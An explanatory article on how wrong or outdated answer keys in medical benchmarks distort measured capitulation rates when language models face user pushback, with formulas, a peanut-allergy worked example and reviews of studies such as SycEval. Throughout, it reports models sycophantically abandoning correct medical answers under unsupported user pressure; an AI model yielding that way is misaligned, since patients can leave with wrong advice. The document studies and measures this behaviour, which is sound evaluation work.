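# How errors in the answer key distort capitulation rates in medical pushback tests

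## How a medical pushback test is scored and what its rate is meant to show

A medical pushback test measures how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, responds when a user disputes its answer to a clinical question. The model answers, a scripted user objects, and the model answers again. Researchers run these tests because language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. This can cause harm in medicine because a patient convinced of the wrong diagnosis may talk the model out of the right one. The result is usually reported as a capitulation rate, the percentage of cases in which the model gave way.

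That percentage normally depends on an answer key, the list of correct answers that comes with a set of questions. The tester needs the key to tell whether a model that changed its answer abandoned a right one or corrected a wrong one. Medical keys contain mistakes, some because the question writer made an error and some because medical advice has since changed. When the key is wrong, the test can penalise a model for accepting a valid correction and reward it for refusing one.

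### One question from start to finish

An invented test question describes a five-month-old boy with mild eczema whose mother and brother both have allergies, and asks at what age his parents should first give him food containing peanut. The options are six months, twelve months, three years and five years. Current US guidelines recommend about six months for a child like this. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended waiting until three years for children with a strong family history of allergy, and it dropped that advice in 2008. An exam writer in 2004 would have marked "three years" as correct, and question sets stay in use for a long time.

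The model picks an option, and the tester marks it right or wrong against the key. The tester then sends the pushback, a scripted message that either just expresses doubt or argues for another option. The model answers again, and the tester records whether the answer changed and, if the first answer was marked wrong, whether the new one matches the key.

Suppose the key is up to date. The model answers "six months", the user insists on three years, and the model switches. The tester rightly records a capitulation. Now suppose the key dates from 2004. The model, which has learned from both old textbooks and new guidelines, answers "three years", and the tester marks this right. The user replies that the answer is six months, and the model switches. The tester again records a capitulation, although the parents now have the correct advice. If the model had kept its answer of three years, the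 tester would have credited it with robustness.

Let K stand for the keyed answer, the one the test set lists as correct, and T for the true answer, the one that current medical evidence best supports. On most items K and T are the same. For a first answer that matches the key, there are four possibilities:

| | Model keeps its first answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Key right (K = T)** | The model holds a right answer. Score: robust. The score is correct. | The model abandons a right answer. Score: capitulation. The score is correct. |
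| **Key wrong (K ≠ T)** | The model holds a wrong answer. Score: robust. **The score is a mistake.** | The model leaves a wrong answer. Score: capitulation. **The score is a mistake.** |

The tester can tell from the data which column a case belongs in, but not which row, because the first answer matched the key in both rows.

Four rates describe what happens, two of them visible to the tester and two not:

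- The measured capitulation rate, C\*, is the share of marked-right items on which the model changes its answer after pushback. In symbols, C\* = P(second answer ≠ first answer | first answer = K).
- The true capitulation rate, C, is the share of truly right first answers that the model abandons: C = P(second ≠ first | first = T).
- The warranted change rate, D, is the share of truly wrong first answers that the model abandons: D = P(second ≠ first | first ≠ T).
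- The measured correction rate, G\*, is the share of marked-wrong items on which the model moves to the keyed answer: G\* = P(second = K | first ≠ K).

C\* equals C when the key is perfect, but when the key has errors, some of the items counted in C\* belong in D. D counts any move away from a wrong answer, even to another wrong one, such as from "three years" to "five years". G\* is stricter because the model has to land on K, but wrong keys distort it too. Under the 2004 key, a first answer of "six months" is marked wrong, and a model that lets the user argue it into "three years" is scored as making a correction.

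### SycEval as a worked protocol

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, ran an early and much-cited test of this kind. They put 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions to three commercial models: ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro. The answers were free text, with no options to choose from, so a fourth system had to do the marking. A separate version of GPT-4o compared each reply with the reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or erroneous, the last label covering refusals and irrelevant replies. (The grader can make mistakes of its own, which are a separate problem from mistakes in the key.)

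The medical questions came from MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 question-answer pairs. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019) describe in *A question-entailment approach to question answering* how they built it. They collected articles from 12 health websites of the US National Institutes of Health and related bodies, and used handwritten patterns to turn the section headings into questions. A section on prognosis became "What is the outlook for" the disease in question, and the text under the heading became the answer. This differs from the description quoted by Fanous and colleagues, which says the collection contains "patient inquiries from real-life situations". The key in a MedQuAD test is therefore a passage of public health information as it stood when it was copied, not a clinician's attempt at the best answer to the question. The text comes from respectable sources, but it can go out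 of date and may not fully answer the generated question.

Fanous and colleagues followed each first answer with rebuttals of four strengths. The simple rebuttal told the model that it was wrong. The second added a claim of expertise, the third a justification, and the strongest a citation with an abstract. Each version contained everything in the weaker ones. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the contradictory material. Fanous and colleagues delivered every rebuttal both inside the conversation and as a standalone message that anticipated the answer, for a total of eight per first answer.

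The key determined which answer the rebuttal argued for. If the judge had marked the first answer correct, the rebuttal argued for an incorrect one, and if the judge had marked it incorrect, the rebuttal argued for the reference answer. A wrong key therefore missorts the first answer, makes the scripted user argue in the wrong direction, and misgrades the reply.

Fanous and colleagues count every change of label as sycophancy. A change from correct to incorrect is *regressive*, and a change from incorrect to correct is *progressive*. Of the 24,000 rebuttals they sent, 15,345 replies survived the removal of erroneous ones, and all three headline rates in Fanous and colleagues use that total:

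| | Replies | Share of 15,345 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | 8,929 | 58.19% |
| Progressive (incorrect to correct) | 6,679 | 43.52% |
| Regressive (correct to incorrect) | 2,250 | 14.66% |

These figures pool algebra and medicine, whose results differ widely. The medical questions account for 1,719 of the 2,250 regressive replies. They supplied 1,560 chains of four rebuttals, or about 6,240 replies, so the regressive rate in medicine was roughly 28 percent, against about 6 percent in algebra. Progressive changes made up around 29 percent of the medical replies, so the models lost right answers on medical questions almost as often as they gained them, at least by the reference text.

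A regressive change can only follow a first answer that was marked right, but the 15,345 replies in the denominator include those that followed an answer marked wrong. The 14.66 percent rate therefore understates C\*, by an amount that depends on how often the models' first answers were marked right. If half of the 6,240 medical replies had followed a first answer marked right, the models would have given way in 55 percent of those cases. If four fifths had, the figure would be 34 percent. The rate would understate C\* even if the answer key had no errors.

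The models' ranking also depends on what is counted. Gemini had the highest overall rate, 62.47 percent, but the lowest regressive rate, 9.25 percent. Claude-Sonnet had the highest regressive rate, 18.31 percent. The denominator may again explain part of this, since a model with fewer right first answers has fewer that it can change to wrong ones.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object to grouping both kinds of change under one name. They repeated the protocol on 400 of the questions with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. With the strongest rebuttal and a more capable grader than the original, 40 replies changed label, 21 of them from wrong to right. They also read the cases their own judge had cleared and found nine in which the model had corrected an error after a valid challenge, all of which the original scoring counts as sycophancy.

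### Three definitions of capitulation

The disagreement over SycEval's label is part of a wider disagreement about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Over 94 percent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Pushback tests use three definitions of sycophancy, which differ in whether the tester needs an answer key.

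One way to score a pushback test is to count any change of answer. The tester compares the second answer with the first and needs no key. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of rate. Nine models read 1,391 case descriptions and ranked possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then pressed a mistaken belief for three turns without adding symptoms or test results. The models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7 percent of conversations. They adopted the patient's belief in 23.2 percent of conversations and moved to a third diagnosis that nobody had proposed in 19.5 percent.

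A rate like this counts a correction as a failure. It also picks up instability, because models sometimes change an answer when the user politely asks again. Manoranjan and colleagues therefore included a patient who asked neutral follow-up questions. In 1.9 percent of those conversations, MedGemma-27B, a medical model, gave up the diagnoses it had rated most confident, compared with 26.7 percent when the patient voiced mild doubt. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, go further by replaying every conversation without the pushback line and subtracting the changes that still occur. Neither control requires an answer key, though Manoranjan and colleagues did use one to choose which beliefs were mistaken.

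Some tests count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. They need the key both to select the right first answers and to judge whether the later answers are wrong. SycEval's regressive changes fit this definition. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, and also drew 500 questions from MedQuAD. It challenged only first answers that the grader had marked correct, and counted how often the model switched to a false claim. Across five open-weight models the rate was 6.99 percent, ranging from 0.41 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12 percent for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Unlike SycEval's 14.66 percent, this figure has the marked-right answers as its denominator, so it is close to C\* as defined above. A licensed physician also checked each false claim, and the team replaced seven questions that failed. This gives some protection against wrong keys,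 because a "false" claim that is actually true should fail the check.

Under one definition, any change towards the user's position is capitulation if the user's message supplied no new facts or argument. Manoranjan and colleagues treat every shift towards the patient's belief as sycophantic because their patient adds no clinical information. In its pure form, this definition needs no answer key, because the tester only has to judge what the message contained.

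In practice researchers often combine it with the right-to-wrong definition. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate two behaviours that a single rate would merge. *Unsupported yielding* happens when the first answer is correct, the user disagrees without giving new information, and the second answer is no longer correct. *Rational updating* happens when the first answer is wrong, the message supplies relevant evidence, and the second answer is correct. Each rate is a share of the first answers that could have shown the behaviour:

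- Unsupported-yielding rate = P(second ≠ T | first = T, pressure without evidence)
- Rational-updating rate = P(second = T | first ≠ T, evidence supplied)

Both formulas contain T, and a tester who has only the answer key must use K instead. So both rates need a key, even though the idea behind them is about evidence.

Separating yielding without support from updating on good evidence matters because the two tend to move together. On four general question sets, small open models yielded without support between 17.1 and 73.6 percent of the time on average, and updated on good evidence between 53.7 and 64.1 percent of the time. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure, its yielding on one fact-checking set fell by 32.9 points, but its rational updating also fell, by about 50. A model can therefore have a low capitulation rate because it has good judgement or because it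 rarely changes its answer at all.

These two definitions do not cover the case where the first answer is wrong and the model changes it after the user objects without giving a reason. This is neither unsupported yielding, since the model has not abandoned a correct answer, nor rational updating, since it has received no evidence. It happens when the answer key is wrong, the first answer matches the key, and the user's unexplained objection happens to be right.

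### When the user is right but gives no reason

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give a reason to call that case capitulation. They argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available when the model made it. The model does not have the answer key, good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and "an unsupported assertion can happen to be true". On this view, the model capitulated when it moved from three years to six months because a stranger told it to, even though the new answer happened to be correct. With a different user, the same habit would have moved it from six months to three years.

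If that is right, it has an awkward consequence for anyone worried about answer keys. A test that uses only bare assertions would be correct to score the peanut case as a capitulation, whatever the key contained. The mistake in the "changed" column of the table would disappear. (The mistake in the "kept" column would go too, because the model did resist an unsupported claim.)

A pushback message without evidence can still give a model a reason to recheck its answer. Huang and Zhang show this most clearly, using arithmetic problems where the written working is visible. When told that its answer might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculated. Its share of replies with visible working rose from 15 percent without pushback to between 70 and 91 percent under four of the six civil pushback lines, and at least 84 percent of those replies ended on the correct side. When the user mildly disputed its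 answer, it gave up wrong answers at a rate 65 percentage points higher than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead deferred to the user. When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, 98 percent of its replies without visible working flipped, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

How far this carries over to medicine is uncertain. A model can redo arithmetic from scratch, while answering a question about when to introduce peanut is closer to recall, though a diagnostic case with a long history does leave something to re-examine. Ping and colleagues found a pattern that seems to point the other way, but only in trials that began with an answer marked correct. In two models, capitulation rose from under 2 percent to about 77 percent as the share of reasoning sentences revisiting the model's own answer rose past 40 percent. Since the key already marked the first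 answer correct, re-examining it could only worsen the score, so the result does not show what re-examination does to wrong answers.

Another reply is that what the user says is itself a kind of evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *BASIL* and compare the model's shift with the one probability theory calls for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users object to 20 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. If the model's answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, an objection lowers that chance to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 44 percent, so the answer is now probably wrong. If the chance started at 95 percent, it falls only to 86 percent, and the model should keep its answer. In a pushback test the scripted user objects to everything, so the objection carries no information, but the model can't tell this from the conversation.

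Shapira and colleagues could accept much of that, since they also think the model should weigh a claim by the credibility of its source. They would still dispute how much weight one unknown user's word deserves. Their objection works against anyone who treats a correct final answer as proof of good reasoning. But it does not show that every change of answer after a bare challenge is deference, and we cannot tell from the two answers alone whether a particular change was.

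The later sections estimate the right-to-wrong rate, C, for three reasons. First, it tracks what happens to the patient, because parents are better off leaving with the correct advice however the model arrived at it. Second, it is the form of capitulation that researchers measure most. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered cases in which a model contradicts a correct answer in favour of a user's error. Third, it is the rate that errors in the answer key distort. A rate that counts any change of answer stays the same even if every key is wrong. So does a rate based purely on whether the model changed its answer without new evidence, provided the tester did not use the key to choose the items or write the script.

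A reader can choose C and still accept the argument from Shapira and colleagues. When the pushback contains no evidence, D is the rate at which the model gives up a wrong answer on the user's word alone. A reader who regards that as capitulation can count it, but only after separating D from C, and the published C\* mixes the two.

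## How often medical answer keys are wrong and how often models agree with them

The difference between C\* and C depends largely on the key error rate, ε, and the agreement with wrong keys, r. Here ε is the share of items whose keyed answer is wrong, and r is the share of those items on which the model's first answer matches the key. A wrong key mostly leads the tester to mark right answers wrong when r is low, and wrong answers right when r is high. Together, ε, r and the model's accuracy determine π, the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong.

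Audits of medical test sets estimate ε at between under 1 percent and about a third. They do not report r, but some contain enough scores to estimate it.

### Why the error rate for MedQA depends on the vote

MedQA is a popular set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) had 18 US primary care physicians relabel MedQA's 1,273 test questions, with at least three physicians per question.

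Each physician first saw the question and its four options without the key. They picked every option they thought appropriate, or none, and noted whether the question relied on something missing, such as a figure or a lab result. Then they saw the keyed answer and could change their own. A revised answer that still left out the keyed option counted as a vote for a label error, and one that contained more than one option counted as a vote for ambiguity. The order matters because someone who already knows the keyed answer may not notice that the question is unanswerable without the missing figure.

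Saab and colleagues combined the votes by repeatedly drawing committees of three from each question's ratings. When they required a unanimous committee, 3.8 percent of questions had missing information, 2.9 percent had a label error and 0.7 percent were ambiguous, or 7.4 percent in total. They discarded up to 20.9 percent of the questions when two votes out of three were enough.

The voting rule makes such a difference because physicians often disagree with each other. Suppose each physician has an even chance of rejecting a key. A committee of three then rejects it unanimously one time in eight, but by majority one time in two. If 95 percent of physicians would reject the key, the two rules give similar results: the committee rejects it unanimously 86 percent of the time and by majority 99 percent of the time. So the questions that only majority voting removes are mostly ones on which physicians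 are split. There seem to be many of these, since the agreement figures in the same study imply that a single physician rejected the key on roughly 15 percent of questions.

For ε, the unanimous 2.9 percent is the better starting point, since a split panel does not show that the key is wrong, and the 20.9 percent also includes questions with other faults. But 2.9 percent could be off in either direction. The physicians spent about four minutes on a question and had no instructions to look anything up, so they probably rejected some good keys. They may also have accepted some bad ones. Before they saw the key, their answers to the same question overlapped by only about 50 percent on average, and afterwards by about 75 percent. Some had presumably overlooked something and others deferred to the key, and the data can't separate the two. (A pushback test poses the same puzzle about a model.)

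Disputed keys are much more common among hard questions. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians worked through 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. The clinicians saw GPT-4's answer but not the key, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions (30 percent), neither clinician arrived at the keyed answer. The key may be wrong on these, but the questions may also just be difficult, or the clinicians' UK training may have led them away from the answer a US exam expects.

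*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a similar audit done by a model. Twelve language models answered a set of medical exam questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the keys for 612 of them: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models got wrong, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve got right. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined Claude's 136 objections and upheld 125, or 20 percent of the audited questions. The rate for the whole exam can't be estimated from this figure, because nine tenths of the audited questions were chosen because the leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models got them wrong. A pushback test that uses only hard questions will likewise have a higher share of wrong keys than the set it draws from.

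### Virology and the other medical subjects in MMLU

MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, several of them medical. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked 100 random questions from each subject and released the result as MMLU-Redux. Their 14 annotators checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key gave that option. They looked for each question's original source and, if they couldn't find it, looked for evidence in textbooks or on government sites.

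In virology they flagged 57 of the 100 questions. The key was wrong on 33. Another 14 questions were unclear, two had unclear options, four had no right option and four had more than one. Many of the wrong keys belong to easy questions, such as one on what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when someone extracted the questions from a virology textbook's materials. The other medical subjects look very different:

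| Subject (100 questions checked in each) | No fault | Wrong key | Other fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43 | 33 | 24 |
| College medicine | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| Anatomy | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Clinical knowledge | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Professional medicine | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The full question sets for these six subjects contain 1,111 questions. At the rates in the table, about 58 of them have a wrong key, and 55 of those are in virology. Pooling all six subjects would give a key error rate of about 5 percent, and leaving out virology would reduce it to about 0.3 percent.

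The low rates may be underestimates. Finding no wrong keys among 100 professional medicine questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so that result does not contradict the 2.9 percent for MedQA. Comparing a question with its source is also a good way to catch copying errors, but it can easily miss advice that has gone out of date since the source appeared.

### MedMCQA and PubMedQA

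The evidence of flawed questions in MedQA and MedMCQA consists of examples. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes one practising physician's review of samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA, but gives no error rates. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams held between 1991 and 2022 and from mock tests. One of its questions asks for the concentration of tropicamide, an eye drop, and offers 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 without units. Another asks when "blockers" are indicated without specifying which kind. The MedQA sample included a question about a photograph of a patient's nails and another about a man with chest pain, but the photograph and the man's ECG were missing.

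PubMedQA's answer key can become outdated even if nobody made a mistake in writing it. Its questions are the titles of research papers, and each answer comes from that paper's own conclusion. If a later and larger trial finds the opposite, the key no longer matches the best evidence.

Other question sets also contain plainly wrong keys. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed a MedExQA question that asked which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, because the keyed answer contradicted established medical knowledge.

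### Keys that software wrote

Answer keys can be much worse when software produces them. MedCalc-Bench asks a model to read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as a risk of bleeding. Its developers made the key by having GPT-4 extract the relevant values from the notes and scripts calculate the scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked the 1,047 test labels by having five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score without seeing the original label. The copies agreed well enough to settle 887 labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5 percent, and another 66 belonged to questions that could not be answered from the notes. At least 27 percent of the original labels are therefore probably wrong or impossible to compute.

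Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the scores on which the original and new labels disagreed most. Their results matched the original label 20 percent of the time and the new one 74 percent. Because these cases were chosen for their disagreement, neither figure describes the whole set, but they suggest that the new labels are usually closer to a physician's judgement. In one error, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. Four leading models of early 2026 were 16 to 23 points less accurate when graded against the original labels than against the new ones.

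*ClinicalBench* (2026) reports a similar problem for questions about hospital records. An emergency physician reviewed 241 reference answers and rated 44 percent fully correct, 19.5 percent in need of revision and 29.5 percent wrong. For example, the software had confused drugs that patients received in hospital with drugs they took home.

Answer keys for questions about patient records can be more accurate than this. Three obstetrics and gynaecology residents checked 100 of the 1,500 items in *ObGynLongBench* (2026). All three gave the same verdict on 90 keys, and at least two agreed on 99. Based on this check, an estimated less than 5 percent of keys are clearly wrong.

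None of these rates applies directly to MedQuAD, the source of SycEval's medical questions. The closest evidence for MedQuAD is a physician check by Ping and colleagues. Seven of 500 questions failed, but the check tested the user's false claims, not the reference answers.

### What each kind of fault does to a pushback item

The audits group several faults under "error", and these affect a pushback test in different ways.

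| Fault | First answer matches the key | First answer does not match the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong key** | The model holds a wrong answer. Leaving it scores as capitulation. | The model may hold the right answer. The scripted user argues against it, and giving in scores as a correction. |
| **Outdated key** | As above, but more first answers fall in this column, because old textbooks also contain the old advice. | As above. The user argues for advice that doctors have dropped. |
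| **Several right answers** | Moving to another right answer does no harm but scores as capitulation. | Moving from one right answer to another scores as a correction. |
| **Missing information** | The model has guessed. Changing the guess scores as capitulation. | The model has guessed. Changing to the keyed guess scores as a correction. |

When a question has no right option, every first answer is wrong, so a model that switches away from the keyed option can't be giving up a right answer.

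Only wrong and outdated keys fit the description K ≠ T. An item with several right answers has no single T, and an item with a missing ECG may have no T at all, since the best reply is to ask for the ECG. A tester can fix a wrong or outdated key by replacing it. An item with missing information must be removed unless someone can restore the information, and an item with several right answers must be removed or given a key that accepts them all.

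The distinction also affects which number to use for ε. In virology it is 33 percent, because the usually quoted 57 percent includes unclear questions. In MedQA it is about 2.9 percent rather than 7.4 percent. The other faulty questions still distort C\* by adding cases that can't fairly be described as abandoning either a right answer or a wrong one.

The number of outdated keys is the hardest part to estimate. Saab and colleagues suspected that MedQA contained some, but their categories do not separate outdated keys from those that were always wrong. The auditor in *From Small to Large* had a separate label for outdated keys. Any estimate will also become outdated, since a key that passes an audit this year can fail it after the next guideline revision.

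### How often a model matches a wrong key

If a study gives a model's score on all items and its score on the clean ones, simple arithmetic gives its score on the rest. Let *f* be the share of flagged items. Then

score on all items = (1 − *f*) × score on clean items + *f* × match rate on flagged items.

Gema and colleagues report both scores for ten of the leading models of 2024. On virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.60 on all items and 0.91 on clean ones. With *f* = 0.57, it matched the key on (0.60 − 0.43 × 0.91) / 0.57, or about 37 percent, of the flagged items. The same calculation gives 28 to 40 percent across the ten models. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show how to estimate r from published scores.

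The 37 percent figure is rough because the score on all items seems to cover all 166 virology questions, while the annotators checked only 100. This means *f* could easily be six points higher or lower, which alone would put the result anywhere from 30 to 42 percent.

A bigger problem is that only 33 of the 57 flagged questions have a wrong key. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the key on about 21 of the 57 (37 percent). If it matched the other 24 at the one-in-four rate of blind guessing, then it matched 15 of the 33 wrong keys, and r is about 45 percent. If it matched half of those 24, r is about 27 percent. If it did as well on them as on clean questions, they account for all 21 matches and r is close to zero. This last case is somewhat plausible, because a badly worded question can still have an answer that a good model recognises. The virology scores are therefore compatible with any r from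 about zero to 45 percent.

The figure for MedQA is much higher. Med-Gemini scored 91.1 percent on all questions and 91.8 percent after Saab and colleagues removed the 6.7 percent with missing information or a label error, so it must have matched the key on about 81 percent of the removed questions. They found that removing questions with missing information barely changed accuracy, which suggests the model did about as well on those as on clean ones. If so, r for the label errors alone is about two thirds.

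Several things could explain the gap between the two sets. If the virology errors arose in copying, any option could have been marked correct by mistake, and a model that knows the subject will usually avoid the wrong one. A disputed MedQA key is an answer that an examiner preferred, and a model trained on similar material may well choose it too. Med-Gemini was also trained on MedQA's training questions, so it had practice matching this exam's keys. Some of the "label errors" are probably correct keys that a hurried committee rejected, and a model that matched those keys answered correctly.

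Models seem to match faulty labels infrequently on MedCalc-Bench, as in virology. Against the original labels, the four models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent on the 887 questions. If they got 90 percent right where the original label was sound, they matched between 5 and 26 percent of the faulty labels. That range is sensitive to the assumed 90 percent, but a low match rate makes sense because a model that reads the notes correctly is unlikely to arrive at a number that came from mistaking haemoglobin for albumin.

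### Memorised keys and outdated medicine

Memorisation can raise r, because test sets are public and a model that saw a question and its key during training may reproduce the key even when its medical knowledge supports a different answer. Gema and colleagues raise this possibility because, in professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on flagged questions as on clean ones. They argue that a model without access to the key should not be able to match it when it is wrong.

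Their own error counts weaken that argument. In professional law, 11 of the 18 flagged questions have more than one right answer, and in formal logic 9 of the 13 do. The key on such a question is normally one of the right answers, so a competent model will often match it without having seen it before. Memorisation may still be part of the explanation, but questions with plainly wrong keys would be better evidence, because a model has no good reason to pick the keyed option.

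A model can also match an outdated key without having seen the test, if it learned the same old advice from textbooks and papers. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) built questions from systematic reviews of medical research and identified 512 whose answers had changed over the years. Eight popular models agreed more with the outdated answers than with the latest ones. A language model generated most of the questions and labels, so those contain errors too. Still, the result suggests that r is higher for outdated keys than for copying errors, and that these models gave the outdated answer more often than the current one.

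Measuring r directly for outdated keys should be feasible. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which one option follows the current guideline, one follows the guideline it replaced, and two follow neither. If the outdated option were the key, r would be the share of first answers that matched it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) includes a condition closer to pushback, in which the model is given the earlier recommendation, without the evidence that led to its revision, and has to give the current one. A model is in much the same position when it answers "six months" and the user objects because the family doctor once said three years.

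Newer models may match fewer wrong keys because they know more medicine. *From Small to Large* found 94 questions on which all twelve models missed the key and at least eight chose the same alternative. The auditor's objection to the key survived on 59 of them, and on those 59 r is zero for every model. They make up almost half of the 125 disputed keys, but the audit could easily have missed wrong keys that every model matched, because it included only 60 of the questions on which all the models matched the key. Wrong keys that every model matches matter most for C\*, and comparing models with each other will not reveal them.

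Because r differs between models, a faulty key distorts some models' scores more than others. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions in 2024, but it tied for first among the ten models that Gema and colleagues rescored on clean questions alone. In a pushback test, two models that are equally firm on right answers can receive different capitulation rates because one starts with the key's wrong answer more often.

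## First answers marked right: when leaving a wrong answer counts as capitulation

When the key is wrong, as in the peanut example, the tester counts switching away from a wrong answer as capitulation. The size of the distortion in C\* depends on how many of the answers marked right are actually wrong, and on whether the model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### The formula for the bias

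Of the first answers marked right, a share π are truly wrong and the rest, 1 − π, are truly right. After the pushback, the model changes a share C of the right answers and a share D of the wrong ones. So (1 − π)C of the marked-right answers are right answers that the model abandoned, and πD are wrong answers that it left. The tester counts both:

C\* = (1 − π)C + πD

Subtracting C from both sides gives the bias, which is the measured rate minus the true one:

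C\* − C = π(D − C)

If the model leaves wrong answers more often than right ones, D is larger than C and the measured rate is too high. If it leaves right answers more often, the measured rate is too low. If it leaves both equally often, wrong keys have no effect on C\*, however many there are.

To find π, start from the whole test. A share ε of all items have a wrong key, and the model's first answer matches the key on a share r of those. Multiplying the two gives εr, the share of all items on which the model and the key agree on a wrong answer. The tester marks a share p of all items right, which is the model's measured first-answer accuracy. C\* looks only at these items, so we divide by p:

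π = εr / p

The tester already knows p, the model's score against the key as it stands, but needs an audit to get the other two numbers. With the estimates above for MedQA (a key error rate of 2.9 percent, two thirds of the wrong keys matched, and a score of about 91 percent), π is about 2.1 percent. For the virology questions in MMLU, 33 percent of the keys are wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 percent. Since r could be anywhere from zero to 45 percent, π could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent.

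The formula is exact if C and D are the rates for the answers that the tester marked right. Using the model's general rates is an approximation, and it is riskier for D than for C because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key is atypical. The model may have learned it from old textbooks or memorised it with the test, and may be less likely to abandon it than to abandon a guess. A tester who estimates D from the model's ordinary mistakes could therefore overestimate the bias.

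### Two models and 1,000 questions

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 40 have a wrong key, so ε is 4 percent. A model's first answer matches the key on 920 questions, so p is 92 percent. Of these answers, 900 are correct and 20 match a wrong key. Those 20 are half of the 40 wrong keys, so r is 50 percent. The share of answers marked right that are actually wrong, π, is 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.92, or about 2.2 percent, which matches the direct count of 20 out of 920.

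Suppose two models take the test and give identical first answers. When the user objects, the careful model abandons 2 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The obstinate model abandons 3 percent of its right answers and only 5 percent of its wrong ones.

| | Careful model | Obstinate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, out of 900 | 18 | 27 |
| Wrong answers abandoned, out of 20 | 16 | 1 |
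| Changes the tester counts as capitulation | 34 | 28 |
| **Measured rate C\*, out of 920** | **3.7%** | **3.0%** |
| **True rate C** | **2%** | **3%** |
| Wrong answers kept and credited as robust | 4 | 19 |

The test ranks the obstinate model first, although that model abandons nine more right answers than the careful model and keeps fifteen more wrong ones. In nearly half of the careful model's recorded capitulations, it abandoned a wrong answer.

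For the careful model, the bias is 0.022 × (0.80 − 0.02), or 1.7 percentage points, so its measured rate is almost double its true rate. For the obstinate model, the bias is 0.04 points. The bias is largest for the models most willing to abandon a wrong answer, so a tester can't correct the ranking by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

By the same arithmetic, an ideal model, which never gives up a right answer and always leaves a wrong one, would change 20 answers and get a capitulation rate of 2.2 percent. Only a model that also refuses valid corrections can score zero. The 2.2 percent matters more as models get better at holding right answers, because C shrinks while the number of wrong keys stays at 20.

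In a real test, the gap between 34 changes and 28 could easily be chance. Adding questions shrinks chance differences but not this bias, so with 100,000 questions and the same rates, the test would rank the obstinate model first almost every time. If the models had matched 12 or fewer wrong keys among their 920 marked-right answers, though, the careful model would have kept its lead.

### Models that give up right answers more readily

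D is not always larger than C, even though a model that knows some medicine should find a wrong answer harder to defend. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put ten commercial models through four rounds of pushback on 1,000 PubMedQA questions, which take yes, no or maybe as an answer. The simulated user first expressed mild confusion, then restated a misconception, offered a personal anecdote, and finally expressed doubt about the AI itself.

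By the fourth round, GPT-5 had dropped 88.4 percent of the answers marked right and 68.4 percent of those marked wrong. If we take these as C and D, D − C is −20 points, so wrong keys make GPT-5 look slightly firmer than it is. Even if 5 percent of its marked-right answers were actually wrong, C\* would be only one point below C.

The other OpenAI models and the Gemini models also tended to hold wrong answers more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only exception. Kim and colleagues report that it held wrong answers through all four rounds at 0.7 times the rate of right ones. Given its first-answer accuracy of 53.4 percent and its overall holding rate of 15.5 percent, it must have dropped roughly 82 percent of right answers and 87 percent of wrong ones. The same errors in the answer key would therefore slightly lower GPT-5's capitulation rate and slightly raise Claude's.

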